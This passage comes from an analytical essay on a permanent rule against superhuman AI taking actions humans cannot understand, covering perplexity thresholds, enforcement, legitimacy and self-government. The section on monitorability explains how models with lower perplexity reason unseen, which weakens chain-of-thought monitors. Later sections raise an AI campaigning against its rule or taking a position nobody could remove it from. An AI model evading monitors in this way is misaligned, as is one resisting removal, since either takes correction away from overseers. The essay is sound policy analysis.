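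OpenAI concedes several weaknesses in the measure. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare, a complaint Microsoft's AI chief has also made, according to PYMNTS. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures. Nobody knows how low the score can go, because some of any text is unpredictable. If the lowest possible log-perplexity were 0.60, to use an illustrative figure, the drop from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of it. A regulator who treated equal drops in the score as equal gains in ability might therefore badly underestimate the last few.

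The most damaging concession is that perplexity misses what a model gains after the first stage of training. A model that learns to reason in writing becomes far more capable, but its perplexity doesn't change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although they are almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. He still thinks perplexity is highly useful and that other companies should publish their scores. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. That makes it hard to pick a safe threshold in advance.

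*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, by Veličković, Barbero and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proves that perplexity can be an unsuitable basis for choosing between models, because a model can be confident about a sequence and still get it wrong. This is less of a problem for Pachocki, who looks at averages over a large body of text and at big differences between generations of models.

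Perplexity also doesn't match what OpenAI wants to limit, which is how smart AI becomes relative to people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predict the next token worse than even fairly small models of the time. By this measure, AI passed humans years ago, when it was still much worse than they were at most intellectual work. Perplexity can show how far a model is ahead of earlier models, but showing how far it is ahead of people would require a different test.

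In December 2026, the pseudonymous draganover raised an objection to the yardstick about monitoring. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collected evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing their reasoning down, so a monitor that reads written reasoning sees less of what they are doing. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI had reported much the same in November. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), they found that lower perplexity improves unwritten reasoning, while later training can make models better at controlling what they write. They called both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

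The objection is a reason to use perplexity as a limit rather than treat lower perplexity as a goal. A company that stopped at a given score would also, roughly, keep its models' unwritten reasoning from growing much further. The limit would be only approximate because some changes in a model's design also increase unwritten reasoning. For example, draganover mentions looped models, which can do more computation before they write anything. The post asks every leading company to publish its models' perplexity and how long a task they can complete without written reasoning. For a threshold about monitorability, task length would be a more direct measure than perplexity.

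Training may also partly restore monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for written reasoning that carries information about its answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance through training that compressed it, and all three improved. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models without this problem. If the method works on the strongest systems, developers could pass OpenAI's first threshold sooner. But a model trained this way can still reason unseen, even though its written reasoning is more informative.

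Even a perfect monitor would not establish that humans can understand the AI's plan, which is what the understandability rule requires. The agency might be able to tell that its AI sincerely intends Plan C to cure people and still have no idea whether the plan will work.

### Binding people who are not yet born

A permanent restriction would bind people who had no say in it. Thomas Jefferson objected to such laws in a letter to James Madison on 6 September 1789. He held that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the world but does not own it and cannot dictate to the next. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about 19 years. After that, most of the people who could have agreed to a law would be gone, and enforcing it would be "an act of force and not of right". By his reckoning,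 a restriction on AI passed in 2027 would expire in 2046.

Later generations can repeal a law they dislike, but Jefferson argued that repeal is much harder than letting a law lapse, because factions capture assemblies, bribery corrupts them and private interests lead them astray. A rule limiting AI would be hard to repeal for the same reasons. For example, a company that had built its business around explaining AI plans to regulators would fight to keep the rule long after everyone else had stopped seeing the point of it.

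Madison replied in February 1790 that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that people who enjoy the improvements take on some obligation to carry out the wishes of those who made them. He also feared that a government that kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age. His first point supports the permanent restriction only if the restriction turns out to be an improvement, as it would if it saved later people from a catastrophe but not if it only denied them cures.

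The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a related objection to constitutional rights in *A Right-Based Critique of Constitutional Rights* (1993). He argued that people who prevent ordinary lawmakers from changing a right are sure they have identified and worded it correctly, and assume that anyone who later proposes a different wording is probably wrong or badly motivated. The objection also applies to a permanent restriction on AI. Its drafters would have to choose one of several meanings of "understand" and prevent people who will know much more about AI than they do from changing it.

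The strongest reply comes from precommitment, which means deliberately restricting one's later choices. The social theorist Jon Elster wrote the classic study of it, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song, which lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. He knows beforehand that his judgement will fail, so he loses no freedom that he values. A society could reason the same way about AI. If thousands are dying in an epidemic and a superhuman AI offers Plan C, ministers will be under great pressure to make an exception. They might be glad that calmer people had made the rule impossible to waive.

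Unlike Ulysses, who ties up only himself, a generation that adopts a permanent rule also binds its grandchildren. Elster came to recognize this problem, writing in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that the makers of constitutions are often trying to bind other people rather than themselves. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron argued that the Ulysses story fits weakness of will much better than honest disagreement. A drinker who hands over his car keys knows that he will be wrong to ask for them back, but later citizens who want to relax an AI rule might have better evidence than the people who adopted it.

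Defenders of permanent rules tend to leave out the end of the story, when the crew untie Ulysses once the ship is out of earshot. Precommitment therefore fits a conditional limit more naturally than a permanent one. To justify a permanent limit this way, a defender has to say that the danger will never pass, because a superhuman AI will always be able to talk people into things. That may be true, but it would also give people a reason to distrust any argument for lifting the limit, including a good one.

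Some constitutions come close to permanence. Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that affect the principle of human dignity or the division of the country into states, but Article 146 allows the German people to replace the whole document. An AI rule could have a similar exit. It could also lapse every 19 years unless people voted to keep it, and then it might last for centuries without any generation having bound another. But each vote would give the AI's developers, or the AI, a new chance to campaign against the rule. Abandoning the rule can also bind later people, if an AI then does something they cannot undo. Keeping choices open can therefore be a reason for permanence as well as against it.

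In the cases discussed so far, later citizens can remove the rule if enough of them agree. They might not be able to if developers trained it into AI systems so deeply that the systems refused every request to drop it, which would itself transfer a small amount of control from people to AI.

### Whether the rule could hold

In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball imagines a company that can do almost everything without human labour. Its AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than human competitors who use AI. The company's managers and owners only slow it down, so they have a powerful incentive to step aside. If the same happens across the economy, people lose their leading role in commerce through ordinary competition, without ever voting to give it up. Ball was giving his own views, not OpenAI's.

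The understandability rule would require a company to keep people on staff who could follow each of its AI's plans, and to wait for them. If a rival of the same size ignored the rule and grew 10% a year faster as a result, it would be about 2.6 times as large after ten years. The company that obeyed would probably not survive much longer. Countries would face the same pressure, with military strength at stake as well as profit.

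AI companies already describe competitive pressure against restrictions much smaller than a permanent one. OpenAI says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Suleyman worries that less safe versions of superintelligence may be able to develop faster and operate more freely. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez explains that no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. She adds that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework let the company consider relaxing its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Under a permanent restriction, companies would have to keep making sacrifices indefinitely and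 trust that their rivals were doing the same.

A law would remove the incentive to go first among those it bound. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, Ball prefers agreements between companies and government, backed by incentives, because he fears that direct regulation would drive AI development underground, as the war on drugs did with the drug trade. The article objects that such agreements would leave a few favoured companies with a monopoly. Under either approach, someone would have to make countries as well as companies comply, and no world government exists to do it.

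Permanence does help in one respect, because a known end date encourages cheating. Suppose two countries know that their agreement ends in 2040. In 2039 neither has any future cooperation left to lose, so each may as well cheat. Since both expect this, neither has much to lose by cheating in 2038, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An agreement with no known end avoids this problem, because a country that cheats can always lose the benefits of later cooperation. A conditional limit also avoids it, as long as nobody knows when the condition will be met. But this argument fails if a single breach puts the cheater so far ahead that it no longer needs anyone's cooperation, as a breach involving superhuman AI might.

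Breaking the rule would also get easier as training came to need less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Ten more years at that rate would bring 15 halvings and cut the requirement by a factor of about 33,000. A model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would then take about 3 × 10^22, well under the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. MIRI wants to stop much of this research for that reason, and it admits that new methods could weaken the agreement. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, someone from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, prefers perplexity to computation as a basis for pacing because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. A limit on perplexity would still apply to a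 model trained with little computation, but inspectors would first have to find the model.

The understandability rule would be harder to keep in force than a ban on building superhuman AI. To break a ban, a government needs chips, electricity, researchers and months of work, and inspectors can look for all of these. Under the understandability rule, the superhuman AI already exists, so a government could break the rule just by asking it for a plan humans can't understand and carrying it out.

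Inspectors might not be able to tell that a government had broken the rule. A trade minister could announce the new farming rules as the work of her own department and give a plausible reason, supplied by the AI, for each one. To show a breach, the inspectors would have to prove that nobody in the department understood why the rules would end the infection. They could question the officials, but the officials could rehearse their answers. Inspectors can't measure a minister's understanding of her own policy the way scientists can measure emissions of the ozone-damaging gases phased out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. When emissions of one of those gases, CFC-11, began rising again, scientists detected the increase in air samples, reported it in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China, after which emissions fell.

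Small risks of failure also add up when a rule has no end. If the chance of a serious breach is 1% a year, the chance of at least one is about 10% over a decade, 63% over a century and 95% over three centuries. A ten-year limit can therefore succeed with much less reliable inspection than a permanent one. How much a breach matters depends on its consequences. Laws against fraud are worth having even though people break them every day. If one country secretly carried out Plan C and harvests failed, its neighbours might notice the damage and press it to stop. But if the breach gave an AI a position from which nobody could remove it, the rule would have failed for good, even if everyone had followed it until then.

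## The argument from legitimacy

Even if Plan C ended the infection, the farmer who lost his export market could complain that nobody had the right to impose rules on him that nobody could explain. The argument from legitimacy turns his complaint into a general principle:

1. Power over people is legitimate only if those who use it can justify it to them.
2. A justification must give reasons that people can grasp and contest.
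3. No such reasons exist for actions beyond human understanding.
4. So an AI may not exercise power through such actions, however good the results.

This section uses "legitimate" in the philosopher David Estlund's sense. As Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Estlund calls a state legitimate if the process behind its commands makes it permissible for the state to issue and enforce them. He defines authority as the power to create duties. In Plan C, the ministry's legitimacy determines whether it may fine the farmer for planting maize, and its authority determines whether he has a duty to plant barley.

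Neither is the same as popularity, since farmers might obey the rules happily even if the ministry had no right to make them. In practice, though, having that right and being accepted probably go together. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that letting people understand and evaluate the reasoning behind decisions also helps them see those decisions as legitimate.

### Why good results are not enough

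John Rawls gave the best-known modern version of the demand for justification. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he held that citizens may use state power over one another on fundamental matters only on terms that all of them, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. He also wanted the full justification of those terms to be available to anyone who wished to examine it.

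Rawls's guidelines let people appeal to common sense, and to the methods and conclusions of science where these are uncontroversial, without expecting every citizen to work through every argument. A ministry could therefore cite an epidemiologist's model that most voters can't follow, but it could not cite the AI's forecast for Plan C in the same way, because scientists have no method for checking it. Rawls meant these standards mainly for constitutional questions and basic justice, so ordinary farm policy would often fall outside them. They might still apply to a plan that decided for years who could make a living from the land in many countries at once.

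In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund argues that expertise alone gives nobody a right to rule. He is responding to the argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, which holds that some political decisions are better than others, that some people are better at finding them, and that those people should therefore have the power to decide. His reply to the would-be ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people know more than others but denies that their knowledge entitles them to power.

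Estlund thinks coercive power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. People can reasonably doubt any test for picking out the wise, because the group it selects may share biases that nobody has noticed. A superhuman AI would leave much less doubt about who knows best, but the worry about unnoticed biases would be at least as strong. Estlund also defends democracy partly because he thinks it makes better decisions than chance would.

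The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), applied this reasoning to computers. Algocracy is his word for a system in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. He worries more that nobody can understand how such systems reach their results than that companies and governments collect data in secret, which concerns many other critics. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.

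Danaher gives the example of Amazon warehouses where software assigns each item to whatever space is free, so a book may sit beside a frying pan. Workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. Danaher fears that public decisions could come to depend on software in the same way, through small steps that each look sensible. He thinks citizens need to know more than the general purpose of a system that has coercive power over them, and must be able to examine the factors that produce its results, though not every detail.

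But Danaher judges procedures by their outcomes as well as by how they treat people. He therefore weighs the loss of comprehension against better tax collection or less biased decisions, and he doubts that resisting such systems altogether would be desirable. His position is much weaker than a ban on incomprehensible actions "however good the results".

### What people need to be told

Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, worked out in more detail why legitimate power requires explanations. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. People who govern must have a right to their power and must use it for good ends and in the right way. Lazar adds a publicity requirement that members of the community must be able to tell whether those who govern them have a right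 to their power and are using it in the right way.

Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 litter wardens by a secret computer draw and keeps no record of their names. A stranger orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. He may be a real warden, but he can't prove it and you can't check. Lazar concludes that the town has tried to give the stranger authority and failed.

Lazar's publicity requirement calls only for explanations that a reasonably competent citizen could use. These would usually be about the decision system as a whole, and should cover matters such as which rules it applies, what evidence it uses and who authorised it. He says explicitly that people don't need a technical account of how an AI model works.

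Ministers could meet part of this standard even for Plan C. They could show who approved it and what data the AI had. Lazar wants to know whether a decision would stay the same under small changes, so they could also rerun the AI with slightly different data to see whether it proposed the same measures. But he also wants to know whether a system reached its decision for the right reasons, and the ministers could say nothing about that.

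*The Right to Explanation* (Kate Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Josef K., who is arrested and executed in Franz Kafka's *The Trial* without ever learning the charge. Because he doesn't know the rules, he can't obey them, contest a mistake or help decide what they should be. Vredenburgh calls being able to do these things informed self-advocacy. She argues that when an institution has power over people that they can't avoid, they have a right to the explanations they need to advocate for themselves in this way. In her view, the institution must tell them why its rules are appropriate and what they would have to do to get a different result.

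In her view, evidence is often no substitute for an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was rejected for several low-skilled jobs. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants would not have known what to do with the same evidence.

Vredenburgh and Lazar both discuss Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly across every fortnight of the year. If a seasonal worker earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the system would assume she earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. It could then demand back benefits she was entitled to while she had no income. Anyone who hears the rule can see what is wrong with it, without reading any code. Plan C's rules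 could contain an equally bad mistake, and reading them wouldn't reveal it because nobody knows what each rule is supposed to achieve.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that people should be able to recognise and anticipate how they are governed, which takes more than transparency. It recommends giving reasons in forms that people in a country already trust, such as hearings and reasoned decisions. The ministry could hold a hearing on Plan C, but the expert witnesses would have to testify that they did not know why the plan should work.

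### How two courts applied the demand

Judges have already had to decide how much explanation people can demand from an automated system. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly with software that compared their pupils' test progress with the state average. The software company, SAS, kept its algorithm secret even from the district. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and the teachers' union sued.

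In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss teachers' claim that their school district had denied them a fair procedure. The school district never checked the teachers' scores itself. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, although he had much better access to the code than any teacher would have. The school district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's score. The judge relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests they could not challenge because their urine samples no longer existed.

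The teachers lost their other claims, including that the system was irrational and too vague. The judge wrote that governments may use "blunt tools" that bring only marginal results. He objected that teachers could not check their scores, but he did not require that they be able to follow the statistics. If a teacher could have rerun the software and got the same score, the procedure might well have been fair even if the teacher didn't understand the score. This reasoning fits a demand for certificates better than it fits the understandability rule.

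The two sides settled the case in October 2017, before a final ruling, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the AFT, a national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them.

European law requires something closer to understanding. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how it had reached that result, the firm told her little more than that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive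 the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and a list of other scores to compare with her own.

The EU's data protection regulation entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union said in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision. MLex reported in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) that the firm has to describe the procedure and principles it used so that she can tell which of her personal data went into the decision. If the firm thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must tell an authority or court, which will weigh her interest in an explanation against the firm's interest in secrecy.

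The Court did not think a complex formula would be enough, since she would not understand it. It suggested that the firm might instead tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. A firm could do this truthfully even if nobody understood the inner workings of its model, by changing the inputs and seeing what came out.

Neither case supports a ban on incomprehensible actions or would help the farmer much. The European right to an explanation covers automated decisions about a particular person. Plan C would affect him through a general trade rule that ministers had adopted, and the regulation gives him no right to an explanation of that rule.

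### Power without reasons that people can follow

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that someone normally has authority over a person if following his directives would let her act better on the reasons she already has than relying on her own judgement would. This account does not start from justification to the people under authority. A hiker who wants to get off a mountain in fog has good reason to follow her guide's orders, even if she doesn't know why the guide turns left. If she insisted on working out each turn for herself, she would lose the benefit of having a guide.

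The farmer, too, has reasons to want the infection gone. If Plan C serves those reasons better than his own judgement would, the AI seems to have authority over him under Raz's test, even though he can't follow its reasoning.

One response is to distinguish practical authorities, which tell people what to do, from theoretical authorities, which tell them what to believe. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* gives the example of the Pope, who is both for Catholics. Raz's test applies only to practical authorities. Proof that an AI knows more than anyone else about infections would make it a theoretical authority. To show that the farmer must plant barley, the AI's defenders would also have to show that obeying serves the reasons that apply to him, including his reasons to keep his farm going.

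Raz also accepted that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well, which leads into the argument from self-government. In a 2006 article, he added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because otherwise they would benefit from following it only by luck. The farmer can't know this about an AI that has succeeded only with smaller plans, but he might if the AI built up a long record with plans as large as Plan C. On Raz's account, then, the objection to Plan C could weaken as the evidence improved, even if no one understood the plan any better.

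Consent is another possible source of legitimacy. Patients already agree to take metformin without a full explanation of how it works, and a country could hold a referendum on letting an AI govern farm trade by methods nobody can follow. Voters would know they were agreeing to something they did not understand, so nobody would have deceived them.

Lazar doubts that consent can justify so much. He argues that people's consent to the terms of digital platforms counts for little, because they have no reasonable alternative and because the data they share also exposes other people. Both problems are worse with Plan C, since farmers who voted no would have to obey anyway, and so would farmers in countries that never held a vote. Lazar also thinks that people must be able to withdraw their authorisation, but by the time voters changed their minds about Plan C, the old export markets might no longer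 exist. A referendum would be more persuasive if it set limits that voters did understand, such as full compensation for lost farms and a trial period after which every country could return to its old rules.

Another argument for obeying an AI draws on Estlund's view that people can have a duty to obey even if they refuse to consent, because refusing would itself be wrong. In his example, a flight attendant is helping the injured after a crash and orders a passenger to assist her. A severe epidemic might create a similar duty to obey an AI. But the passenger can see what the orders are for, and the attendant's authority over him ends with the emergency. At most, the example supports brief authority during an emergency.

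### Experts, institutions and second-hand reasons

People already live under many decisions they don't understand. Few citizens can follow a central bank's economic models, but hardly anyone concludes that the bank has no right to set interest rates. If citizens themselves must understand the reasons for every exercise of power, most modern government is illegitimate.

Danaher answers that deference to experts is a compromise between good outcomes and good procedures, which people should give up if they ever find a way to do without it. He adds that the compromise may fail if the gap between experts and everyone else becomes much wider. He makes a significant concession by accepting that decisions can be tolerably legitimate even when most people do not understand them.

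A better answer is that other people can check the bank. An opposition party can hire economists to read the same models and criticize them in public, so a voter who can't judge the models can at least hear informed people disagree. Danaher is suspicious of this too, since it makes citizens depend on an expert elite. But several experts working for rival parties are much less dangerous than a single group that answers to nobody. Under Plan C, neither side would have experts who could do this checking.

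The objection is harder to answer when it is about institutions instead of experts. Nobody understands the whole economy, so nobody fully understands what a new tariff will do. Governments adopt such policies all the time, and many turn out badly. Why should people accept a minister's misjudged tariff but reject Plan C?

Lazar considers a related objection, that humans often don't know why they make their own decisions. He replies that an official can still say which procedure she followed, what evidence she used and what rationale she offered. By the same reasoning, the minister's forecast may be wrong, but she has given a reason for the tariff that her opponents can attack. Anyone who uses the argument from legitimacy against Plan C therefore has to accept the uncomfortable consequence that a bad policy can be legitimate if the reasons for it are mistaken but intelligible, while a good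 policy that nobody can explain cannot be.

In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that a government can give reasons for its decisions even when its methods are incomprehensible. They say American law does not require anything close to total transparency, and that an agency can meet legal demands for reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. A ministry could say what goal it gave the AI, what data it supplied and how well the system did in tests. These reasons support trusting the plan without explaining why it works, but people can understand and dispute them.

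Vredenburgh also lets institutions use complex algorithms, as long as simpler rules explain their decisions. Computer scientists can build a simple version of an opaque model and test whether it gives the same answers on new cases. This works for credit scoring because a lender can compare the two on thousands of applicants. Plan C is a single case, so if the AI offered a simple explanation of how the trade rules would stop the infection, the ministry could not test whether it matched the reasoning behind the plan.

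The strength of Coglianese and Lehr's reply therefore depends on what the farmer is entitled to contest. He could argue that the ministry had chosen the wrong goal, that its tests were too easy or that his compensation was too low. He could not dispute the claim that his market had to go rather than somebody else's, because nobody would know what that claim was based on. If Plan C placed the same small burden on everyone, reasons for trusting the AI might be enough, but they are much less satisfying for people who have to bear most of the burden.

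### Public rules and private treatments

The argument is far weaker against Plan B. Lazar discusses the objection that most people would rather have a mysterious treatment that works than a less effective one that doctors can explain. He thinks this preference makes sense in medicine because researchers can test treatments in randomised trials and patients have good reason to trust their doctors, who also want them to get well. These conditions are often missing when institutions use computers to govern.

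Plan B would meet the first condition after its trials. A patient could refuse the drug, so hardly anyone would be exercising power over her. That would change if the government made the drug compulsory or stopped paying for any alternative. Officials would then owe her a justification, but they could base it on trial results, which she could have other people check.

Under Plan C, ministers would issue the rules and officials would enforce them, so strictly speaking the AI might only advise the people who exercise power. The argument still applies, because the ministers would have no better answer for the farmer than the AI has. But it supports a restriction on using unexplained plans to govern people, which is much narrower than the understandability rule. That restriction would not cover an AI that designed a better battery by incomprehensible methods, because the AI would not be governing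 anyone.

The restriction would cover some companies as well as governments. Lazar counts companies as governing when they set and enforce the rules of an institution, as social media platforms do when they decide which posts to remove. The same reasoning would apply to a company whose AI decided who could find work or borrow money.

Even in that narrower area, neither Lazar nor Vredenburgh supports an absolute prohibition. Lazar thinks a valuable enough end can justify illegitimate power if no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable, though he thinks some wrong remains. Vredenburgh recognises a right only if nobody could reasonably reject the burden of respecting it. If Plan A would save almost as many lives as Plan C, Lazar and Vredenburgh would both have good grounds for rejecting Plan C. If only Plan C would work, people dying of the infection could reasonably object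 to a right that kept them from being cured.

### Why proof of good values would not remove the objection

Even if inspectors could prove that an AI wanted exactly what people want, and so had no hidden aim in Plan C, the farmer could still make the same complaint, because it was never about the AI's motives. Lazar observes that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, simply because he is a dictator. If that is right, progress in alignment would never remove the need to justify power to the people under it, and a rule based on that need would have no natural end date.

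This is the main reason the argument could support a permanent restriction, though none of these authors proposes one. Vredenburgh's right to explanation does not expire, but it permits opaque systems if institutions can explain them in simpler terms. Lazar treats legitimacy as a matter of degree.

The argument also supports a permanent limit only in the sense that the rule stays fixed while the set of permitted actions grows with human understanding. Once people understood Plan C, ministers could give the farmer's grandchildren reasons they could examine, and the objection would no longer apply.

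A permanent restriction is also an exercise of power over people. A patient in 2090 who could be saved only by a forbidden plan would be entitled to ask why she must go without it. Officials could give her a reason she could understand, which is that nobody can explain the plan. But if the rule could not be repealed, she could not change it even by persuading every living voter. The argument from legitimacy can therefore support a rule with no end date only if later citizens can repeal it.

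## The argument from self-government

Suppose the health agency's AI could explain everything. It proposes new trade rules, gives the farmer reasons he can examine, and answers his objections, and he eventually agrees. The ministers agree too, as they have with all its other proposals for thirty years. Everyone has received the justification they are owed under the argument from legitimacy. But the people of this country may no longer direct their own affairs, because the AI decides what to propose and when, and they learn each time that it was right.

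The argument from self-government has two premises. The first is that it is valuable in itself for people to choose their common future and change course when the results disappoint. The second is that people can't direct their future by choosing among options they don't understand. The conclusion is that when an AI acts in ways beyond human understanding, people lose some control over their future, even if the action benefits them.

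### Is steering worth anything in itself?

In a *New York Times* analysis that the Bulgarian site Taralej republished, Ezra Klein (2026) asks Americans to imagine a red button. Pressing it would make China so dominant that Americans could barely grasp what was happening at the frontier of science, the economy or geopolitics. In return they would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and machines that do their work, but they could never regain control. Klein thinks many technologists hope for a more extreme version of this future, with AI in China's place. Anyone who hesitates to press the button seems to value control for more than the comforts it brings.

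The hesitation could have other causes, though. Americans might fear that China would break the bargain later, or simply dislike coming second. In *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following in Silicon Valley, blames a nationalist outlook for much of the resistance to rule by AI. He prefers to see the state as a service that provides public order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, he argues, cities would eventually let them do it, and he doesn't see why legislators or presidents should be treated differently.

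John Stuart Mill answered a similar view in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He imagined a perfectly good despot, a man of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". He thought the people's minds and moral sense would shrink, because people with no say in public business have little reason to think about it. This is a good reason to value steering, but only for its effects on people. If they could develop just as fully by running orchestras and football clubs, Mill's argument would be much weaker.

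Dean Ball of OpenAI defends human control on other grounds, calling his position "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient, he told an audience at Harvard in October 2026 that humanity's record of building society and civilisation justifies its continued control of events. He said AI systems might join the conversation, but it would remain a human one. The article objects that Ball values human activity just for being human, regardless of its quality. It is also hard to see why building something should entitle the builders' descendants to run it forever.

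A more ordinary case supports the first premise better. Suppose a thirty-year-old woman's parents choose her job, home and husband, and choose better than she would have. Most people would say she has lost something, even though her life goes well. The loss is harder to see in politics, because one voter among 50 million has very little control anyway. Still, many people care that decisions come from a process they can join, and would give up some wealth to keep it. That makes the premise plausible, but leaves open how much wealth, or how many lives, self-government is worth.

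### Why steering requires understanding

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote the prologue to *The Human Condition* (1958) soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. She observed that scientists could express truths in formulas and prove them by building things that worked, but could no longer put those truths into ordinary speech. People might therefore never be able to think and talk about things they could do. She warned that if know-how became permanently separated from thought, people would become "helpless slaves", more of their know-how than of their machines.

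Arendt saw this as a political problem because people conduct politics by talking. Citizens who can't discuss what they are doing can't deliberate about whether to do it. She distrusted the political judgement of scientists because they worked in a world where speech had lost its power. She proposed no limit on machines, though she suggested that people might come to need machines to think and speak for them.

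Her argument needs a qualification. Few citizens have understood nuclear physics, but they have argued about reactors and bombs for decades, and some countries have closed their reactors as a result. They could do this because they had a fair idea of what reactors and bombs do. Citizens would be in a similar position with Plan B, the molecule that nobody can explain, once doctors had tested it. With Plan C, the farming and trade rules, they would not know what they were choosing.

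Suppose the AI tries to leave the decision to people by offering the ministers two versions of Plan C. If nobody can tell what difference the choice would make, the ministers may as well choose at random. If they rely on the AI's summary, it will largely determine their choice, even if the AI doesn't intend it to. A summary that mentioned different effects might have led them to choose the other version.

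OpenAI claims that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control. The best reading I can find of this claim is that an AI cannot give people a decision they are unable to make, even if it is aligned with their wish to stay in control and would presumably help them do so where it could.

### The quarrel over handover

In November 2026, the value of human control became a matter of public dispute. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) described a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large companies. He casually told her that he expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this, but he saw no other option and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found such views common there. She objects that even in the hopeful versions, people are kept comfortable but no longer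 decide the direction of their civilisation, and she can't see where most of humanity would get to consent. She wants many more people to join the debate.

Ball raised a similar alarm in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from his Harvard lecture. The title refers to the expectation, whispered or unspoken, that AI will end humanity's leading role in the world. He grants that people might benefit tremendously if the machines held them in high regard, but he warns that people might also become steadily less relevant, or that a few might hold extraordinary power over the rest.

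Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were people familiar with the company's internal discussions. The reasoning she describes starts from self-driving cars. Once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. By the same logic, people who kept control after AI became better than them at curing diseases and averting disasters would be acting foolishly, and perhaps wrongly. Executives at rival companies disagreed publicly. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a handover of society. The executives' companies compete with Anthropic, which is a reason to read their remarks with some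 caution.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the same day. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints much of his statement. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word against governance by AI".

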